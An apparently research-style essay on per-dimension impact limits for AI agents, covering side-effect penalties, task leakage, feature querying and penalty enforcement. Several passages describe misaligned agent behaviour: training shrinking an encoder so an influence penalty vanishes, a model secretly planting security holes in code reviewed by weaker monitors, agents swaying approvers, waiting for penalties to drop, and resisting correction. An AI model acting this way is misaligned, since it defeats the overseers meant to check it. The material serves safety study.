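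Task Informed Abstractions trains two models side by side. The task model learns to predict the reward. The distractor model learns to rebuild as much of the image as it can without containing anything that predicts the reward. The agent then plans using only the task model.

A safety designer could keep the distractor model and monitor it. It already takes the agent's actions as an input, so it could in principle show how they affect things unrelated to the reward. The method doesn't do this, and it assumes that the two parts of the state never affect each other, so it couldn't represent heat passing from the server room, a relevant variable, to the office, an irrelevant one.

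Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, tested what happens when the agent's own actions cause the distraction, as when a dancer's shadow moves. They put a running cheetah in front of 2,500 backgrounds, with the agent's last action and the time determining which one appeared. Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs performed poorly. DreamerV3, a general-purpose world model, reproduced the background accurately but lost parts of the cheetah.

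Hutson and colleagues then built a method that gives more weight to the parts of the image that affect the agent's choice of action, and it was about twice as robust to such distractions. But the background in their experiments is a side dimension in the sense used here, since the agent's actions help determine it and the task doesn't need it, and their method succeeds by giving it less weight. Training a household robot the same way could remove the vase from its world model, so the encoder used for a safety limit should be separate from the one the agent uses to plan.

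### The SafeLife experiments

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes an early experiment that used a learned factor to reduce side effects. It applied attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, in SafeLife. SafeLife is a set of simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced these worlds, had stated that attainable utility preservation and a similar method, relative reachability, needed more research before they could work in such large, changing worlds.

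The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. There were fragile green patterns nearby, and disturbing them did not change the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of each run differed from how they would have been without the agent.

Training had three stages. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train an encoder that reduced each view to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task with a penalty for actions that changed the amount it could obtain.

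The researchers compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, simple version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

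An agent given a simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks but earned less reward. In the task where cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

Nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered, so this was an advance on the small gridworlds used before. But we learn little from it about limiting separate dimensions. Turner and colleagues did not test whether their single number corresponded to the green cells or to any other single feature. When they replaced the encoder with a random projection, which combines pixels with arbitrary weights, side effects still fell by 48 per cent in the task with randomly appearing cells, but only slightly in the others. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so tracking almost any goal would detect some of the damage.

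In most settings, encoders with 4, 16 or 64 dimensions led to more side effects than the one-dimensional encoder, apparently because their auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. Those rewards were random mixtures of the encoder's dimensions, so the experiment never penalized influence on each learned dimension separately.

### When the factors change

A model that keeps learning may change the meaning of its factors, so a limit set last month may now apply to something else. The guarantees above allow the factors to change order. If the office was factor 2 and retraining makes it factor 7, a limit stored under number 2 protects the wrong thing. Few studies seem to have measured how factors drift when a world model keeps training, but results from Locatello and colleagues suggest that a different random seed is enough to change the factors a model learns.

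Even a small rotation matters when the agent's influence is uneven. Suppose factor 2 used to be the office temperature and, after an update, leans ten degrees towards the server room:

```
new factor 2 = 0.985 x2 + 0.174 x1
```

With one unit of energy over three steps, the agent could move the old factor by 0.28 and can move the new one by 0.41. If the new factor leaned ten degrees the other way, the agent could move it by 0.26. The agent would therefore appear to have gained or lost influence even though neither it nor the building had changed.

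Freezing the encoder prevents this, and Turner and colleagues did so in SafeLife. But a frozen encoder can't represent anything that becomes important later. Even in SafeLife, side effects tended to increase when the agent trained in more worlds.

The alternative is to match the factors again after every update. Lippe and colleagues suggest that, for BISCUIT, a few labelled examples would show which learned factor corresponds to which variable. A designer could also run the old and new encoders on the same observations and calculate R² between every old factor and every new one. Each old factor should have one strong match and no others. If it has two moderate matches, the factor has split or mixed, and its old limit should not apply until someone has measured the agent's influence again.

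### When the agent supplies the representation

The designer could take the dimensions from the agent's own world model, since a capable agent probably has the best one available. Naiff and Goel let the agent estimate the features in their impact measure, but they note in a footnote that this assumes the agent does not tamper with its own model.

The factors can go wrong even without tampering, because the agent also supplies the data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports an experiment with a simulated arm called Reacher. Training identified the true state when the data covered the arm's possible states evenly, but not when the data came from an agent pursuing a goal, because that agent visited only a small part of the state space. Likewise, if the cooling agent's routine always changes both rooms together, a model trained on its logs may be unable to tell them apart.

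Training can also weaken the measure directly. Suppose training penalises the agent for its influence on each latent factor, and can adjust the encoder as well as the agent's behaviour. Shrinking the office factor to a tenth of its size cuts its Gramian entry from 0.08 to 0.0008. If the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every factor, the agent's measured influence on the office falls from 1.58 bits to 0.06. The penalty almost disappears, although the agent can heat the office as much as before. Dropping the factor would remove the rest of the penalty. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because changing the encoder may be the easiest way for training to reduce the penalty.

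The SafeLife agent could not do this, because the researchers fixed both the encoder and the network that computed the penalty before penalized training began. Any limit on learned factors should at least take this precaution. The encoder's training data should also come from somewhere other than the agent's normal work. Random exploration was enough for SafeLife, but random commands would almost never find a password or delete a database, so people would have to deliberately change each important side dimension while recording the data.

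## Can the permitted dimensions be named without giving away the task?

A limit on influence is supposed to protect the world whatever task the agent has. But a designer who makes a relevant-dimensions split, dividing the dimensions into those the agent may influence and those it may not, has to know which ones the task needs. The cooling agent needs the server room, and anyone who reads "server room permitted, everything else limited" can guess most of its job. Task leakage is the extent to which a split reveals the task or requires its author to know it.

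People can object to leakage for different reasons. One is that listing everything a task may change could be as much work as specifying the task properly, and a designer who could do that would have less need of a limit. Another is that the list can reveal something about the task to other people. For example, if a company lets an agent edit only the files on one supplier, whoever maintains the permissions learns that something is happening with that supplier.

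The most serious reason is that a split derived from the agent's objective may be wrong in the same places as the objective, which is where a safeguard is most useful. If the objective and the safeguard each fail on one task in ten, they fail together on one task in a hundred when their errors are independent, but on one in ten when the safeguard has the same errors as the objective.

Telling the agent which dimensions are permitted usually gives nothing away, because the agent already has the task. One chapter of Turner's thesis studies an AI system that does not know its objective at first and has to do well on average over the plausible ones until a person explains. Learning the permitted dimensions early would help that system know which objectives to take seriously.

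### Measuring leakage in bits

If T is the task and S is the split, we can define leakage as the mutual information between them:

```
leakage = I(S; T) = H(T) − H(T | S)
```

This is the number of bits that a reader of the split learns about the task. Mutual information is symmetric, so the split's author must have known at least this much about the task. There seems to be no published definition of leakage for limits on influence, but *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) uses a similar measure, the mutual information between an agent's goal and its action in a given state. The paper adds a multiple of this quantity to the agent's reward. A positive multiple trains the agent to signal its goal, and a negative one trains it to hide it.

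Suppose a description of the world has 1,000 dimensions, every task needs exactly five of them, and all sets of five are equally likely. Then

```
number of possible splits = (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120
                          ≈ 8.25 trillion
leakage = log2(8.25 trillion) ≈ 43 bits
```

Those 43 bits don't include which way each dimension should move, which would take another five bits, one per dimension. If the task sets an exact target for each dimension, out of 1,000 possible values, the targets take 50 bits, so the split contains less than half of the full specification. It shows what the task is about but not its goal. For example, an agent that keeps the servers cool needs the same permission as one that tries to overheat them.

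A designer who gets the sign of an objective wrong can still get the split right, so an error in the objective need not carry over to the split. But this also means the split gives no protection inside the permitted dimensions.

The 43-bit figure is high because the example assumes that readers know nothing about the task beforehand. Leakage can never exceed the reader's initial uncertainty. If readers already know that an agent does one of 16 equally likely jobs, and each job has a different split, the split leaks four bits, which is enough to identify the job.

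A designer can reduce leakage by permitting dimensions the task does not need, chosen at random:

| Dimensions permitted, including the five needed | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.9 |
| 50 | 21.9 |
| 500 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Halving the leakage takes 45 unnecessary permissions, and eliminating it removes the limit altogether, so a designer should not minimize I(S; T) for its own sake.

### Numerical limits reveal more than a list

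Researchers have studied a related kind of leakage in concept bottleneck models. These are neural networks that first score an input on concepts people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predict a label, such as the species, from those scores. People can inspect the scores and correct them. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the leakage of one concept as the extra information its learned score carries about the label, beyond what the true concept carries:

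```
leakage of concept i = max( 0,  [ I(learned i; label) − I(true i; label) ] / H(label) )
```

The measure was close to zero for models that turn each concept into a yes or no before predicting the label. In models that pass on a graded score instead, the decimals can carry hidden information. Two graded models had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the label. When the researchers replaced the learned scores with the true concepts, one model lost no accuracy and the other fell 67 percentage points short of the accuracy it could have reached.

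A split can also leak information about the task through the numbers it contains. If each of the five permitted dimensions gets one of 16 possible ceilings, chosen to suit the task, the split can leak up to 20 bits more, for a total of 63. A ceiling of 1.5 degrees on the server room suggests that the task needs a change of about 1.5 degrees. A ceiling that allows warming but not cooling also reveals the direction. Using a few standard ceilings for all tasks would avoid most of this leakage.

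A designer could estimate leakage by training a classifier to guess the task from the split. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests a control. It retrains each model on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the image or its class, so any accuracy above chance must come from a leak. Likewise, if a classifier still guesses tasks better than chance from shuffled splits, it must be getting information from something other than the split.

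*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model confined to those concepts reached 47.6 per cent accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed channels reached 73.3 per cent and, with suitable training, still responded well to corrections. That trade is reasonable for a classifier, but the comparison with limits on influence is imperfect, because unnamed channels there would let the agent change parts of the world that nobody had permitted it to change. An incomplete list still makes the task harder, which puts pressure on designers to add a bypass.

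### One list per task, or one list for everything

The obvious way to get a split is for a person to write one for each task. This works best when the dimensions already have names and the task touches few of them, as with the lists of authorized changes used to test office agents. It works badly when the task needs many intermediate changes. A housekeeping robot asked to clean the floor also changes its own position, its battery level and the state of several doors. The robot can't move if the author forgets to include the battery, while adding "doors" to be safe also permits the robot to leave an outside door open and let a pet escape.

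The designer can use one fixed list of protected dimensions for every task, such as the fire alarm, the payroll and the backups, rather than write a new list each time. A fixed list reveals nothing about the task because it is always the same, and an error in one task's objective can't affect it. Its main fault is that it omits any dimension nobody thought to include.

Exceptions are another difficulty. Suppose one task in 20 is a test of the fire alarm, and the designer lifts the alarm's protection whenever the task requires it. Averaged over all tasks, this leaks only 0.29 bits about the task. But when the protection is lifted, a reader learns 4.3 bits, and the alarm is unprotected during the task most likely to damage it.

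As a compromise between these two options, a designer could write one list for each role, such as cleaner or accountant. If 1,000 equally likely tasks fall evenly into eight roles, the list reveals three of the about ten bits needed to identify the task. Organizations already assign employees' permissions this way. But every task then gets the permissions of the most demanding task in its role.

### Asking about the uncertain dimensions

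Instead of classifying every dimension in advance, a designer can let the agent ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into three groups. Free features are ones the agent knows it may change, locked features are ones it knows it must not, and the rest are unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise. It then looks for the best plan that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed:

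```
maximize    sum over states s and actions a of  x(s, a) × r(s, a)

subject to  x(s, a) = 0  wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed
```

Here r is the reward, and x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. Further constraints make x consistent with how the world works.

Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which answers could matter. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible, and the fastest route crosses a clean carpet. If the carpet is locked, the next best plan is to move a box and open a door. If that box is locked too, the robot moves a second box instead, and if both boxes are locked, it walks around them and opens the same door. The carpet, the two boxes and the door are therefore relevant, but a third box and another door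 are not, because no best plan would change them, whatever the user said about the other features.

The algorithm finds these features by locking larger and larger sets of relevant features and planning again each time. It skips any set for which it already has the best plan. In the example, it could skip 11 of the 16 possible sets.

The agent may then ask one question about a fixed number of features, k. It chooses the question by minimax regret. For each possible question, it finds the user preferences under which some other question would be better by the widest margin. That margin is the question's maximum regret, and the agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

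Over three steps, the cooling agent can warm the server room by one degree if the office is locked and by 1.75 degrees if the office is free. Not asking about the office could therefore leave it 0.75 degrees short, and this shortfall is its regret. Asking about the outdoor temperature instead would be just as bad as not asking, since no plan can change that temperature.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms of 36 squares with ten carpets each. It always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over simpler rules was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

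The method assumes that the agent starts with a safe plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop that assumption and let the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose there are two routes, one that changes features A and B and another that changes A and C. A has a 0.5 chance of being free to change, and B and C each have a 0.6 chance. A robot that begins with the feature most likely to be free asks 2.24 questions on average. A robot that begins with A asks 1.7, because a "no" about A rules out both routes and ends the search.

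Their algorithm generalizes this idea. It chooses questions that make the most progress towards either conclusion, because a "yes" would remove many ways of failing or a "no" would rule out many plans. In rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, it needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took 41 seconds to compute each question with 14 carpets. In a larger room with 40 carpets, one version of the algorithm remained the closest to a robot that knew all the answers in advance.

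This option deals best with labour and shared error. The agent's planner finds the relevant features, and a mistaken reward can lead to pointless questions but can't unlock a feature without a person's consent. The questions give away the task because they depend on the agent's plans, but this matters only if an outsider can read the questions.

The algorithms also assume a complete model of the world, features that people understand, and permissions that don't depend on each other. Their locks restrict effects rather than influence. A "yes" normally allows any amount of change. Zhang and colleagues discuss one refinement, which lets the robot open a door if it closes it before the end, but for a temperature the robot would have to ask how much change is allowed.

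Measuring influence on each dimension could help choose which questions to ask the operators. Arbital suggests that even an impact measure that can't tell good effects from bad could be used to sort a plan's effects by size, so that the operators can be shown the large ones. If each dimension had its own tolerance, the agent could list every dimension where it might exceed that tolerance. But Arbital warns that an agent that benefits from approvals may try to influence the people who give them, so the agent must not prefer a "yes".

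People can also give feedback after seeing what the agent does. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, and proposes learning about such effects from users. However, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that one correction changes many features at once. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also ends up higher and further from the table. The paper proposes keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person move an object instead, so that only the object can explain the correction. This could teach an agent about protected dimensions one at a time, but only for things that a person can pick up and move.

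### Learning the split from the reward

If the agent has a reward function, a program can work out which dimensions affect the reward and permit those. Denoised MDPs already sort learned factors partly in this way. Nobody has to write a list or answer questions, and if the reward function is correct, the division into permitted and unpermitted dimensions will be correct too.

If the reward is wrong, the split can be backwards. Suppose a help-desk agent earns a reward for every ticket marked "solved". The status field affects the reward but the customer's broken printer doesn't, so the split lets the agent change the status field freely and limits its influence on the printer. A person listing the permitted dimensions by hand would probably have included the printer.

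A learned split saves labour but loses the independence that made the limit useful. It may still be useful as a first draft for a person to check, particularly if they look for permitted dimensions that only record success.

### Two readings of "sparse"

Krakovna's "sparse empowerment constraint", which limits most but not all dimensions, has two readings. If E_i is the agent's influence on dimension i and b_i is the ceiling for that dimension, they are:

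```
Named exemptions:   E_i ≤ b_i  for every dimension i outside a chosen set P

Limited number:     E_i > b_i  for at most k dimensions, whichever they are
```

Krakovna wrote that an agent should have large effects on the parts of the environment relevant to its objectives, which suggests that someone knows which parts those are. But in statistics, a sparse list of numbers has few nonzero entries, wherever they are in the list, which favours the limit on the number of dimensions.

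Limiting the agent to changing at most k dimensions reveals nothing about the task if k is the same for every task. If the designer adjusts k to the task and there are 1,000 dimensions, k reveals at most ten bits. A limit of five would also block some large accidents, since cutting off a district's electricity would change far more than five dimensions.

But the agent chooses the dimensions. If the cooling agent also controlled a radiator in the office and k were one, it could leave the server room alone and heat the office by 1.75 degrees without breaking the limit. With k equal to five in a world of 1,000 dimensions, it could choose from more than eight trillion sets of five dimensions, some of which include the fire alarm and the payroll.

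A fixed list of protected dimensions would cover those two cases, and combining it with the limit on the number of dimensions still reveals nothing about the task. This combination is probably the best a designer can do without knowing the task. It is still a loose constraint, because k has to be large enough for the most demanding task, and the agent may use its allowance of k on any unprotected dimensions.

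### Resources that help with every task

Some dimensions, such as an agent's money, computing power and access, are useful for almost any task. Turner proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. The thesis repeats Marvin Minsky's example of an AI system that is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to improve its chances.

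Any rule that lets the agent change whatever would help with the task will therefore tend to permit changes to its resources. Under the definition Zhang and colleagues use, the agent's bank balance is relevant if at least one optimal plan would change it. Learning which dimensions to permit by checking which ones raise the achievable reward would have the same problem.

Low leakage is no evidence of safety, because the least revealing entries on a list of permitted dimensions may be the most dangerous. If 95 per cent of tasks permit the agent to influence its budget, seeing "budget" on the list gives a reader only 0.07 bits of information about the task. Seeing a dimension that one task in 200 permits, such as the temperature of a particular room, gives 7.6 bits.

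Turner's theorems count possible reward functions, not the tasks people actually assign. An agent adjusting a cooling dial for an afternoon has little need for a bank account, so a person writing the split can leave money out of the permitted dimensions. The danger is greatest when a program derives the split from optimal behaviour and nobody reads the result. When a task needs resources, the designer can let the agent spend up to a fixed amount but not acquire more. This limit reveals little about the task, because it would look the same for most tasks.

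### What follows from a finished task

Completing a task has further effects, and some of those effects are the reason for doing it. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, patients live longer, the population rises and hospitals lose income. Limiting change along those dimensions would give the system a reason to prevent the benefits, so someone has to permit that change.

The list of permitted dimensions grows quickly when it includes their consequences. Suppose each dimension directly affects three others, and the designer follows the consequences for four steps. One permitted dimension can then add as many as 120 others, and five can add as many as 600, in a world of 1,000 dimensions. If the consequences follow from a known causal model, the longer list reveals no more about the task than the original five entries did, but it permits the agent to influence far more dimensions.

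The designer also cannot permit everything that a completed task causes. In an example from Arbital, an AI system has to paint all cars pink. People noticing their pink cars is an acceptable consequence. But if the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume their surroundings, that destruction is also a consequence of the painted cars. The system could permit only typical consequences, since most ways of painting a car lead people to notice and very few lead to self-copying machines. But when an AI system shuts down a nuclear power plant, this rule would permit a typical release of radioactivity, and people want as little as possible.

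Another approach, which Krakovna suggested on AXRP, is to reset the baseline once the agent reaches a state in which the task is complete, so that whatever follows counts as normal. She described this as a bit hacky and said she had no good answer to the problem. A reset would also fail to hold the cooling agent responsible for a side effect it had already set in motion. When the counter-steering plan ends, the office is bound to warm past its limit, and a baseline reset at that moment would include this warming.

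To separate the two kinds of consequence, someone must either judge which ones people want or limit the routes by which the agent may cause them, as in path-specific objectives. Arbital offers a modest fallback for narrow tasks. If only a few wanted consequences are large, operators can approve those by name and limit everything else. That seems workable for a server room, where the wanted consequences might be fewer crashes and a lower electricity bill. It would be much harder for a general-purpose invention. Daniel Filan's example on AXRP was an AI system that invents the internet, after which people do many things nobody could have listed.

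### Goals, values and representation

Three of the requirements Turner once listed for impact measures are directly relevant to splits. The measure should work with any goal. It should not depend on detailed knowledge of human values, because learning those values might fail. It should also produce the same result however one describes the world. Turner no longer endorses grading impact measures this way, but the three requirements are a good test of what a split can achieve.

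A fixed list of dimensions, a limit on the number of dimensions affected, and Turner's attainable utility preservation with random auxiliary goals are all independent of the agent's goal. Independence from human values is harder to achieve. A list of protected dimensions depends on what people want to protect, but a limit on number appears neutral because it treats all dimensions alike.

No useful split meets the third requirement. The counter-steering plan changes the server room's temperature by 1.375 degrees and the office's by 0.1, so it changes two dimensions. But we could describe the building with one variable that measures changes in exactly that proportion and another that such changes don't affect. The plan would then change only one dimension. For any plan, we can choose a description in which it changes only one dimension or one in which it changes all of them.

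There is a short argument that the problem is general, though nobody seems to have published it in this form. Suppose a rule takes an unlabelled list of numbers describing the world and specifies which directions of change are permitted. Describing the same world with a different list of numbers can turn any direction into any other. If the rule's answer must not depend on which description is used, the rule has to permit either every direction or none.

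To do better, the rule needs information from outside the list. It could use the reward, which would make it depend on the goal, or what people care about, which would make it depend on values, or names someone has already given the variables, which would make it depend on the representation. Even the reward is not quite enough, because it can pick out the server-room temperature in any description but doesn't determine whether the rest of the world consists of an office and the outdoors or of two mixtures of them.

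Depending on the names is a minor problem for a database, where the software already enforces them and people already use them, but a serious weakness for an agent that learns its own factors from images. In both cases the names reflect human values, because people name what they care about, so a limit on the number of dimensions is only as neutral as the description that defines them.

On AXRP, Krakovna, who doubts that a useful impact measure can be neutral about values, mentioned an example from Stuart Armstrong. A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the bucket held ordinary water, nobody minds, but if it held some special kind of water, the spill matters. The size of the change doesn't distinguish the two cases. This raises the question of why anyone should build a separate impact measure instead of teaching the agent human values in general. Krakovna was unsure, but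 thought that people would find a separate low-impact part of the objective easier to interpret. A split is unusually easy to interpret, because a person who knows the building can read the list and notice that the fire alarm is on the wrong side.

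## How can a limit on each dimension be enforced?

A designer can enforce a limit, such as a ceiling on the office temperature, by training the agent to stay under it, writing the reward so that the agent gains nothing by changing the office, or checking every change and blocking those nobody permitted. Training and rewards affect which actions the agent chooses but leave all of them available, whereas a check can make some unavailable.

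### One price per dimension

An influence budget is an upper limit on the agent's influence over one dimension. If I_i is the agent's influence on dimension i and b_i is the budget, the designer's problem is

```
maximize    expected task reward
subject to  I_i ≤ b_i   for every side dimension i
```

Most learning algorithms maximize a single number, so they can't use these limits directly. The standard solution in optimization is to charge the agent a price for each limited quantity. Mathematicians call this price a Lagrange multiplier, written λ_i here:

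```
maximize   task reward − sum over i of λ_i × (I_i − b_i)

after each round of training:   λ_i ← max( 0, λ_i + η × (I_i − b_i) )
```

Each dimension's multiplier rises while the agent's influence on that dimension is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under the limit. The step size η sets how fast the multipliers change. The method is old, but no published work appears to apply it to an agent's influence on separate dimensions.

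A penalty on influence can only work where the agent's behaviour changes its influence. Suppose an office agent could do its job from an ordinary account, or could first obtain an administrator's password. The password would let it rewrite the payroll, so a penalty on influence over the payroll would train it not to obtain the password. In the server-room system, however, the Gramian is the same in every state, so nothing the agent does changes its influence on the office, and training can only reduce the effect it actually has there.

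To see how the price works in that system, let the reward be the number of degrees by which the server room has warmed at the third step. The price applies to the office's largest departure from normal up to then. An agent that always picks the best plan for the current price behaves like this:

| Price per degree of change in the office | Server room warms by | Office changes by up to |
|---|---|---|
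| Below 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.4 |
| Between 1.25 and 3.75 | 1.375 | 0.1 |
| Above 3.75 | 1 | 0 |

No fixed penalty weight reliably limits the change in the office's temperature to 0.05 degrees. When the weight is near 1.25, reducing it slightly quadruples the change. Armstrong and Levinstein feared this kind of jump when they imagined lowering a penalty until the system became useful.

An adjustable penalty weight works better, but it enforces the limit only on average. With a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 1, the weight climbs from zero to 3.75 in about 50 rounds. After that, the agent alternates between the plan that changes the office by 0.1 and the plan that doesn't change it at all. The average change is 0.05, but every other round exceeds the budget. A learning algorithm that changes the agent's behaviour gradually would make the change vary less from round to round, but the limit would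 still apply to an average. That may be good enough for a temperature, but for a patient's only file, an average of 0.05 deletions per run means losing the file in one run out of 20.

Separate weights for each dimension also respond to problems that a single weight misses. Suppose the agent uses 180 per cent of its office budget and 20 per cent of its medicine fridge budget. The average is 100 per cent, so a single weight adjusted to the average would not change. With separate weights, the office's would rise and the fridge's would fall.

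A single penalty weight can at least be based on how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an agent that starts with a provisional goal and has a probability p, at each step, of learning the true one. Until then, it does best by maximizing the provisional reward minus a penalty for losing the ability to achieve the other possible goals. The weight on that penalty is p/(1 − p). If the designer expects to correct the agent after ten steps, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9; if after two steps, p is 0.5 and the weight is 1. But the penalty averages over all the possible goals, so the weight doesn't limit the change in any one dimension. Turner et al. also warn that an agent that values its own future abilities may try to prevent people from correcting it.

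### Adjusting the penalty during deployment

The method of Overman and Bayati, called Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps a single weight but adjusts it while the agent works. At each step the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, scores every action. The penalty Δ for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the fallback. The system carries out the action with the highest value of

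```
usefulness − λ × Δ
```

and then observes the loss ℓ, which runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a harmful one. The designer chooses a target rate of harm, α, and the weight changes after every action:

```
λ ← λ + η × (ℓ − α)
```

With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, so λ has no net change when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the 5 per cent target.

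The same bookkeeping leads to a guarantee. At some level of λ, written λ_max here, the system always chooses the fallback, which by assumption does no harm. The weight therefore can't rise more than one step above that level. Since all the increases and decreases must add up to the difference between the final weight and the starting weight λ_0,

```
average loss over T actions  ≤  α + [ (λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1 ] / T
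```

If λ starts at 0 and λ_max is 3, the bound with these settings is 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 5.1 per cent after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. But somebody has to find a harmless fallback and observe the losses, and the overseers have to score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had a secret instruction to plant a security hole in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, each seeing only the patch, the problem and four random files from the project. The fallback was the patch that took the least effort.

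| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates follow the targets closely, but at the 5 per cent target the system recovered only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the fallback from the unsupervised agent. Once the method has limited how much harm gets through, the amount of useful work that gets through with it depends on the overseers' skill.

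The results were better in text-based games that come with labels for unethical actions. In one game, a target of 10 per cent cut the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In another, the rate fell from 30 to 8.2 per cent and the agent kept about three quarters of its reward.

A third experiment comes closest to treating dimensions separately. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons, and each species had its own overseer. The researchers compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one at nearly the same overall rate of harm, about 22.5 per cent of steps. The agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs with the adjustable weight. But the system added the eight penalties together,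 and the loss recorded only whether the agent had harmed any species, so an agent that harmed the same species every time could have met the target just as well.

The guarantee could cover each species separately if each had its own target, loss and weight. Suppose no action is more useful than the fallback by more than B, and each species' overseer scores any action that harms the species at least κ away from the fallback. Once the weight for a species reaches B/κ, the system never chooses an action that harms that species, for any non-negative values of the other weights. The argument about increases and decreases then applies to each weight separately. Overman and Bayati prove the B/κ threshold for a single weight but don't extend it to several.

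Even then, the limit would apply to a long-run rate, which Overman and Bayati acknowledge is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The penalty's weight also falls while the agent behaves well, so an agent that wanted to do one very harmful thing could wait until the penalty was low enough.

### Taking away the motive

Prices and penalties discourage an agent from changing a side dimension. A designer can instead make sure that the agent gains nothing by changing it. To find where an agent could gain, researchers draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points represent the agent's decision and its reward.

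Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define a control incentive as a reason to use a decision to steer a variable. They prove that a diagram allows one exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the impact incentive, which exists when every optimal course of action moves a variable away from its baseline, whether or not the movement helps. A diagram allows an impact incentive when the decision affects both the variable and the reward. If the cooling agent's reward depends only on the server-room temperature, the two tests give these answers:

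| | Could the agent have a reason to steer it? | Could pursuing the reward change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Server room | Yes | Yes |
| Office | No | Yes |
| Outdoors | No | No |

Now suppose the reward also includes a rating from the office manager. The manager's opinion then lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward, so the agent could gain by flattering or misleading the manager. Fixing this by rewarding the right opinions would be hard, because nobody can say which opinions are right.

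Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part of the world delicate. It is hard to write a reward for, and deliberate action can easily harm it. Other examples are a person's political beliefs, the market price of an asset (since steering it may be illegal) and the computer that calculates the agent's reward. The proposed remedy scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part:

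```
ordinary objective:       reward from action a, given the delicate state
                          that a would produce

path-specific objective:  reward from action a, given the delicate state
                          that a default action would have produced
```

The agent's choice can't alter the delicate state that enters its score, so it has no reason to steer it.

In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. On that assumption, pushing would not clear the short route, so the agent takes the long one. If the person has already fallen into the river for some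 other reason, the agent takes the short route. It responds to the delicate state without trying to bring it about, although many people would want it to help the person in the river.

The designer has to predict what the delicate state would have been. The most principled method is to simulate a trusted course of action. Simpler methods are to assume a rule for how the state usually develops or to hold it fixed at its present value. Over more than one time step, the designer can't find the required reward through experiments alone, because nobody can observe an action's results in a world where part of the state behaved as if the agent had done something else. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions, as well as a correct diagram.

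### Side effects without a motive

Marking the office as delicate would not change the cooling agent's behaviour. Its reward never depended on the office, so there is no incentive for the marking to remove. To warm the server room as much as possible in three steps, the agent would still heat the office by 0.4 degrees.

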